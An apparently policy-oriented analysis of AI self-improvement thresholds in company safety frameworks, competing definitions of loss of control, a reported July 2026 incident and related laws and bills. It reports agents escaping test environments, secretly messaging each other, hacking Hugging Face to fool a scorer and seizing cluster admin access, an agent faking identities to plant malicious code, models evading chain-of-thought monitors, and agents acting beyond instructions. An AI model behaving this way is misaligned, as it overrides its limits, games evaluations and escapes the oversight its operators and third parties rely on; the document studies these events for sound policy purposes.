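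OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and covers AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still classified models by these levels in November. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

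The table paraphrases their thresholds. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of September 2025. Anthropic's older thresholds come from its May 2025 policy, and its newer ones from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced the structure that version 3.4 still has.

| Policy | Threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
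| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic until February 2026, lower level | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Stronger security, and a written case that the model will not pursue dangerous goals of its own |
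| Anthropic until February 2026, upper level | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, arrive in one | Security that could stop a state from stealing the weights |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers | Regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Very strong security, and a safety case before wide use |
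| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strong security, and a safety case before wide use |

Most of these thresholds compare either AI with a human worker or the pace of progress with an earlier pace, and the two types require different evidence.

### Comparing AI with a worker

To find out whether AI can do a researcher's job, a company has to choose tasks that represent the job, have people and the model do them under similar conditions, and compare the results and the cost. Then it has to decide how much the parts of the job it didn't test matter. For example, a junior researcher also notices that an experiment is pointless, or asks a colleague why the numbers look odd, and these things are hard to turn into scored tasks.

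Job titles also make vague thresholds. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet GPT-6 Astra, released three days earlier, did not count as High for self-improvement. OpenAI could defend both positions, since an intern is not a mid-career engineer. But the framework requires stronger security only at the engineer level, so that requirement depends on a distinction that even human managers argue about.

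A threshold based on a job can also shift when the job changes. If AI takes over the coding that Anthropic used to give new researchers, the company will hire them for other work, and a model that could do all of the old job may still fail at the new one. OpenAI avoids this by measuring how much a model helps its researchers relative to how they worked in 2024.

### Comparing progress with the past

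A speed threshold needs a unit of progress and a baseline. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 measured progress in effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Its baseline was the growth rate from 2018 to 2024, when Anthropic estimated that the effective training compute of the world's best model rose about 35-fold a year. The company would cross the threshold if it saw or projected two years of growth at that rate, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35), within one year.

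Anthropic's threshold is unusually precise for a safety framework, but it doesn't require AI to be the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic could in principle have crossed it just by buying chips. Google DeepMind's acceleration level does require AI to be the cause, so someone has to work out how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Outsiders could not check that part of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

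OpenAI measures progress in "generational" improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. Its framework gives four weeks as an example of how long such a step would take at the Critical pace, which is five times that of 2024. This implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and the one for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. If that step was as large as the one from o1 to o3, progress was 2.5 times as fast as in 2024. If it was twice as large, OpenAI was at the Critical pace, but would still have had to sustain it for several months to meet the threshold. Release dates show only roughly when a company made its progress, and better dates would not settle how large a generational improvement is.

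*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and two others. It argues that the threshold comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before anyone declared it crossed. That figure is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the old speed produce 35 months of progress. Three months would produce 15. The objection applies only to the speed test, because OpenAI's framework also treats a superhuman research agent as Critical, and such an agent could appear before the acceleration does. But OpenAI would have to recognise the agent, and "superhuman" is no easier to measure than "generational".

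The essay's other objection is that OpenAI certifies itself. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. This seems to me the most serious of the three objections, because outsiders who helped apply a vague threshold could also help make it more precise.

The essay proposes instead that development should halt when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months, or about 330 working hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours of November 2026, it will reach two months around the end of 2027. Unlike OpenAI's version, this threshold has a unit, a number and an outside judge. But it measures how well a model does long tasks, not whether AI research is speeding up.

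### How the companies rate their newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the High threshold for self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model at High and that GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting this, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if it mattered most.

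OpenAI's several kinds of evidence about its own acceleration don't carry equal weight. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for the High decision from "additional informational assessments". A day after the card came out, a second *Research acceleration* report covered how much researchers use agents, how many experiments they run, how much code they change and what they think of the tools, and included OpenAI's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index. Only the index measures how good the resulting models are, since the other measures track activity or opinion. OpenAI had cautioned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

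Anthropic's August estimate, that AI had not yet doubled its pace, relies more openly on judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A model that recognised a capability test could also deliberately do badly and stay below a threshold. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. It therefore makes sense that Google DeepMind's version 3.1 puts stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) in the same chapter as automated research.

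### What happened as models got closer

Companies have loosened or rewritten their promises as their models approached the thresholds. OpenAI originally said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, after an April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Safety experts were split over the update, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

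Anthropic made the larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment and the entry-level researcher threshold, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated research.

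Anthropic (2026) defended the revision by arguing that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company can achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would determine how fast the field moves. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it judges both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

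The case against the revision is that a promise to pause is only useful if the developer keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it withdrew the promise when competition made it harder to keep. Anthropic could also have treated unclear test results as a reason to assume that a model had crossed the threshold until someone showed otherwise. Its point about rivals is harder to dismiss, but that is an argument for binding every developer at once, which only governments can do.

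OpenAI may have reached one of its own Critical thresholds in the summer of 2026, though for cybersecurity and not for self-improvement. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have already crossed the Critical threshold, and that the company had pledged to pause development if that happened. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might be Critical.

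OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold indefinitely, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training continued under stricter security. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the determination.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted after the 2025 revision that OpenAI had not yet specified any for Critical models. OpenAI wrote them in August, when it already had the model, and judged them adequate itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework at the same time. It is also unclear who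 inside OpenAI does this work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

### What a law could borrow

The parts of these thresholds that would be most useful in a statute are the ones with a number or a date. Anthropic's old speed threshold specified a unit, a baseline period and a multiple, so two analysts who disagreed about the same data would at least be measuring the same quantity. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline would stop a threshold from drifting as jobs change. A statute would also do well to copy Google DeepMind (2025), which extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds, so the reviews do not have to wait for a public release.

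The best candidate for a threshold comes from OpenAI's day-to-day monitoring rules, not its framework. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they are still uncertain, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas under the frameworks companies have usually carried on despite uncertainty. Pausing a single training job causes little disruption, but false alarms would make the rule far too drastic for a whole data centre. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

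Companies can use words such as "superhuman", "substantially" and "adequate" in their own policies because they decide what the words mean. If a statute used them, someone else would have to decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls version 3.1 an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. The same is true of OpenAI's decision that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and Anthropic's estimate that its speed-up was below a factor of two.

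Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to its list of versions and the July document. If a law only required each developer to obey its own current framework, a developer could also move the threshold as its models approached it. A statute would therefore need to set the wording itself or give a regulator the power to approve changes.

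## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

The companies' thresholds measure what a model can do or how fast research is moving. A model could cross all of them while its developer could still switch it off, and a weaker model could escape a careless developer's control. A legal power aimed at loss of control therefore needs its own definition of control. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), most writers don't define control, even when they discuss its loss at length.

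### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would come about anyway does not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning the lottery does not count as control either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

A thermostat, for example, might keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A person chooses the temperature and can change it. A sensor repeatedly measures the temperature, and a switch turns on the heater when the room is too cold. The heater has to be strong enough for a blizzard, and the sensor has to take readings often enough to be useful. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from the study of control systems that means having enough possible responses to match any change in the surroundings. The parts also have to work towards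 compatible goals, which they would not do if the air conditioning were set to a lower temperature than the heating.

If any of these conditions fails, the person has lost control of the temperature. This includes a very cold night when the heater works correctly but is too weak. Most people would call that an undersized heater, but the definition covers inadequate machines as well as ones that don't follow instructions. The person can still turn the heating off, however. Chin and colleagues allow for this by treating control as something that a particular person or group has at a particular level, so someone can lose control of the temperature and keep control of the heating.

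Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find and fix faults in its software. Unlike the thermostat, the agent sets some smaller goals of its own along the way. Chin and colleagues describe such systems as setting goals, but leave open whether they are conscious. The company steers the agent mostly through instructions, limits and incentives, much as a delivery firm steers its drivers.

The conditions for control are much harder to meet with an AI agent. The company has to notice what the agent is doing, understand it and step in before the damage is done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That averages about five a minute. A security team that read the logs every morning would step in too late, even with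 an off switch that always worked.

This account is more useful for explaining how control fails than for deciding when a government should act. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, for example if fake evidence written by AI overwhelms the courts. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this kind have been possible for a long time. A power to shut down an AI system needs a narrower criterion that concerns the system itself. The account's conditions still give an inspector useful things to check, because people need to know when to use an off switch as well as have one.

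### Grading events by severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade events by severity, meaning how many people they harm and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This gives three categories:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
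- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 scenarios were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and they classed eight of these as bounded loss of control and four as strict loss of control.

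Stix and colleagues put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion. They took the $1 billion threshold that American officials used in 2011 to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. The same officials used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so choosing that threshold would have put the boundary more than ten times lower. None of the 12 scenarios fell below $1.4 billion, but they reflect what researchers worry about and may not show where control ends.

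A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the two scales are one in practice. This can give odd results. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of private computers and then did nothing would count as a deviation because it caused so little economic damage, even though nobody could remove it. An agent that destroyed $2 billion worth of records would count as more than a deviation, even if its operator regained control a minute later.

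In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under this definition, the idle copies count as loss of control and the destroyed records do not, which reverses the earlier classification of both cases. The definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of control because it depends on whether people can regain control, though a legislator would still have to decide what counts as "extremely costly".

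Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed only early signs of the necessary capabilities and that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. The second judgement was out of date by July, when large groups of agents were working together for days on projects that nobody had given them.

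### Choices a law has to make

Whether an AI system obeys instructions is a separate question from whether people can stop or correct it. Operator disobeyed but was easy to stop. A model whose weights are public may follow every user's instructions even though its developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people could also cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

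A law that applied whenever an AI system disobeyed would be triggered every day. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions is technically a loss-of-control event. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also sets a low bar by requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A law that applied only when a system could no longer be corrected would cover far fewer cases, but the best proof that a system met this test would be a failed attempt to correct it.

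Lawmakers also have to choose whether to define loss of control as a single incident or a lasting state. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, describes a state in which the system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that the operator can no longer contain the results or return it to an earlier, safe condition. Part of that state can exist before anything goes wrong. A company with a broken off switch cannot stop its agent even while the agent is behaving well, and it might discover this only through a drill. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute expects control to be lost gradually, and it has a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Such a scale suits regular inspections, but an emergency order is easier to base on an incident because an incident has a date.

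People can also give up control without a system escaping. For example, a benefits office might let AI decide every claim, and the staff who once did the work might leave. The office could still switch the AI off, but then claims would go unpaid. Chin and colleagues and the Singapore Consensus count this gradual handover as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge it but focus on systems that actively undermine control, and Stix and colleagues leave it out because its effects are so uncertain. In the benefits office, a shutdown order could do more harm than good. A rule requiring the office to keep enough trained staff would help more, but it would have to apply years earlier.

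The last choice is whether the loss has to be irreversible. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control", and the Singapore Consensus still uses that phrase. The report's 2026 wording covers losses that are either extremely costly or impossible to reverse, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plan on the distinction between the two. Reversibility matters even more for a legal power to order a shutdown, because the order can work only while control can still be regained. A law that required proof of irreversibility would allow the order only after it could no longer work. Officials also probably won't know on the first day whether recovery is possible.

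### Self-improvement is a separate question

None of these definitions mentions self-improvement, which can happen with or without a loss of control.

| | People can direct, correct and stop the system | People can no longer do so |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is improving AI** | AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, and Google's engineers decide which changes to adopt | A research system secretly makes each successor harder to correct (hypothetical) |
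| **AI is not improving AI** | An office assistant sorts emails with fixed permissions | An agent copies itself to computers its operator cannot reach, with the same abilities as before (hypothetical) |

A law triggered by self-improvement could apply to Google's engineers but not to the agent that copied itself. Self-improvement and loss of control are still connected, because if each new model acts faster and in more ways than the last, its overseers need faster and more varied responses too.

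### The July 2026 incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many training runs, it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages or what they meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

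In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. Some of the 898 tasks were impossible. The 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost it on 13 July.

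Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder reported that their aim was to steal the answers. The agents could already produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check.

The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the runs to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

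OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had not covered these tests, but OpenAI found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example.

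Other organisations had similar trouble. According to Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, Anthropic admitted to three incidents of its own, the earliest in April. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. In September, OpenAI told ITPro that the Hugging Face incident was still its most serious (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

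### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Many reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", including Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley objected to the word "rogue" in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. Buckley compared the models to a dog sent to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and its owner should have shut the gate. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* also holds OpenAI responsible, for giving the models a task with "no answer, and no way to quit".

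Haggstrom accepts Buckley's facts but thinks the conclusion is misleading. In the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI, a machine told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal relentlessly. It never adopts a goal of its own, so it would not count as rogue in Buckley's sense either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still describes it as a misaligned AI going rogue.

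Evidence published in August makes Buckley's July comparison less convincing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, though some refused. Others risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which surprised Cotra (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the agents to break into particular programs, not to trick the scorer. It thinks training may have encouraged them to do so, because earlier agents had earned rewards for similar cheating.

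There is also little evidence that the agents were plotting against people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but admits that it is hard to describe what the agents did without human terms.

Lawmakers can avoid this argument by leaving "rogue" out of the statute. The word suggests a motive. An official would struggle to establish the motive within hours, and it made no difference to Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI could still direct, correct and stop its agents matters more, and the answer depends on which definition is used.

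| Definition | Was July a loss of control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for a time | OpenAI did not notice what was happening soon enough to act |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer the agents |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguably, until 19 July | The early repairs did not restore a safe state, but the later shutdown did |
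| Stix and colleagues | Probably not | It was a deviation unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says future models could make "real loss of control" possible. Cotra thinks the next step could be a group of agents that hides inside an AI company and keeps running, and in August expected leading models to be able to do this within about six months. If the company could not find or remove the agents, the incident would come much closer to the stricter definitions.

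The 11 days from 8 to 19 July are the hardest to classify. OpenAI probably could have stopped the agents at any point, since it began stopping them on the day of the alert. If control only requires the ability to stop a system, OpenAI never lost it. But the people who could have stopped the agents did not know they needed to, so it is hard to say they could have done so "reliably".

Hugging Face could cut the agents off from its own servers, but it could not stop them from running and didn't know whose they were. Even if the FBI had been able to order an immediate shutdown when Hugging Face got in touch, the FBI would not have known which company to send the order to.

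## How do current laws and bills define these events?

A reporting law could have helped with that problem, because it requires developers to tell officials what their systems have done. Several such laws now exist, and other bills would add audits, monitoring or bans. Only one of these measures, a federal bill, includes shutdown orders, though separate proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the UK amendments do too. The reporting laws and related bills regulate four things: the harm an AI system causes, how it behaves, how a company built it, and what it is capable of.

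The laws of California and the European Union are already in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The American federal texts are all proposals. Any bill that has not passed both houses of Congress by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Laws that wait for harm

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

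The law does not define loss of control, so a court would have to choose between definitions as different as those of Chin and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues. The choice might rarely matter, because the law also requires an injury, and few incidents would cause one. If an agent copied itself onto thousands of computers beyond its developer's reach but injured no one, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control.

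Very large property damage can also make an escape reportable. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If that harm occurs, the developer must report it. A California State Assembly committee analysis notes that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

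A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule gives little early warning of a loss of control, because the developer doesn't have to warn of the risk until someone has been hurt, unless the event qualifies under another heading.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so they could not wait until they had finished investigating.

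An earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate was much broader. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. It would also have required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased that risk. The final version dropped both provisions, but developers must still explain how they manage the risk of models getting around oversight inside the company.

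Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit does not require an incident, but a yearly one would be slow to find an ability that arose overnight.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also defines a reportable event by its effects. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report a "serious incident". The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but the list does not include loss of control.

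The EU AI Act's Code of Practice (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible sources. This definition is clearer than anything in the two American laws and requires no injury, but it governs only which risks a company must assess and limit. The duty to report still depends mainly on harm, although the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

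### Behaviour that counts before anyone is hurt

One definition in California and New York law does not require harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

It is doubtful whether this definition would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They broke out of their test environment and tried to fool an automatic scorer, but a scorer may not count as a control or monitoring. Investigators also found that the agents were rarely trying to deceive people. However, the exception for deliberate tests of deception probably would not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. California's other definitions would not have required a report either, since nobody was injured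 and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill dated 22 July, would go further. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that the draft already included incident reporting. The bill borrows California's list of incidents but drops the injury requirement for two of them. Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, and any case in which its weights are accessed, modified or removed from the company without authorisation. They would have 72 hours to do so after forming a reasonable belief that such an incident had happened.

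In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were getting online and leaving each other messages. If this behavior counted as loss of control, a report would have been due more than five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is hard to say whether the event counted as loss of control, because the FRONTIER Act does not define the term either. The omission is more serious here because the Act, unlike California's law, does not narrow the term by requiring an injury. Companies would be filing reports every day under the broadest definitions, while under the strictest OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report even in July.

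The same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Loss of control alone would not be enough. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of disaster, it could be "present", and therefore "imminent", even if the disaster were years away.

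Under one provision, a suspension would also cover any model developed afterwards that was trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights, unless the order provides otherwise. This would prevent a company from avoiding the order by using the suspended model to train a new one.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that acts against its instructions, departs from its operators' rules, pursues goals they did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. Any one of these is enough, so the July agents would clearly qualify, but so would a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when told to write one. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part before releasing an advanced model. A broad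 definition is less harmful in a testing programme than in a law authorising shutdowns, because testers can record a trivial failure and continue.

### How the model was built

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan in August 2026, would set new conditions on the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests developers' frontier models before release. NIST could sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to research and develop the model. For example, NIST could ask for an estimate of how much AI was used "without human review", and for the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to measure the model's ability to do AI research by itself.

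This is the closest any of these texts comes to measuring AI R&D automation. Asking companies for their method is sensible because they could count the same work very differently. The bill does not define human review, so each company could decide whether a quick glance counts.

It also sets no threshold that triggers a required action, and it applies only to developers that sign a testing agreement. A company could avoid disclosing its figures by refusing to sign, and NIST would then lose the chance to test the model under such an agreement.

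The sponsors' press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), cites an AI system that broke out of its test environment the previous month. But measuring AI's share of research would not have revealed that breakout.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal rules were in place and a new agency approved the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The agency would also license the training and release of frontier models, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

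The scope of the ban on recursive self-improvement would depend heavily on how the term is defined. Under Anthropic's strict definition, the ban would prohibit nothing that exists today, while under IST's it might prohibit the way the leading companies already work. The ban on systems changing their own shutdown controls is much easier to apply, because an inspector could compare the controls before and after a change and check who authorised it.

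### What the model can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI systems based on their abilities, whether or not they had caused harm. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, the ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

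The first definition may already cover some existing models, depending on what counts as a "broad range" and which people the models have to match. It would be hard to show that any model meets the second, because testers could ask a model for a plan to disempower humanity but could not safely find out whether it was able to carry the plan out. Developers who could go to prison would need to know before training whether their next model would be illegal, and neither definition makes that clear.

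### The texts compared

| Text and status | Event defined | Elements | Harm needed? | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force, and New York RAISE Act, enacted | Effects: loss of control | Undefined loss of control, plus death or bodily injury | Yes | Developer first, then a state office reviews the report | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
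| The same two laws | Conduct: deception | Deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, with materially increased catastrophic risk | No | As above | As above |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Audit duty, with no incident required | Large frontier developer | No | Independent auditor | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, in force | Effects: serious incident | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Yes | Developer first, then the EU's AI Office | Report |
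| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Capability and conduct: loss-of-control risk | People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model | No | Developer, with the AI Office overseeing | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Conduct: loss-of-control scenario | Any one of several kinds of disobedience or subversion | Not for most kinds | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing before release |
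| FRONTIER Act, proposed: reporting | Loss of control, undefined | None given | No | Developer | Report within 72 hours |
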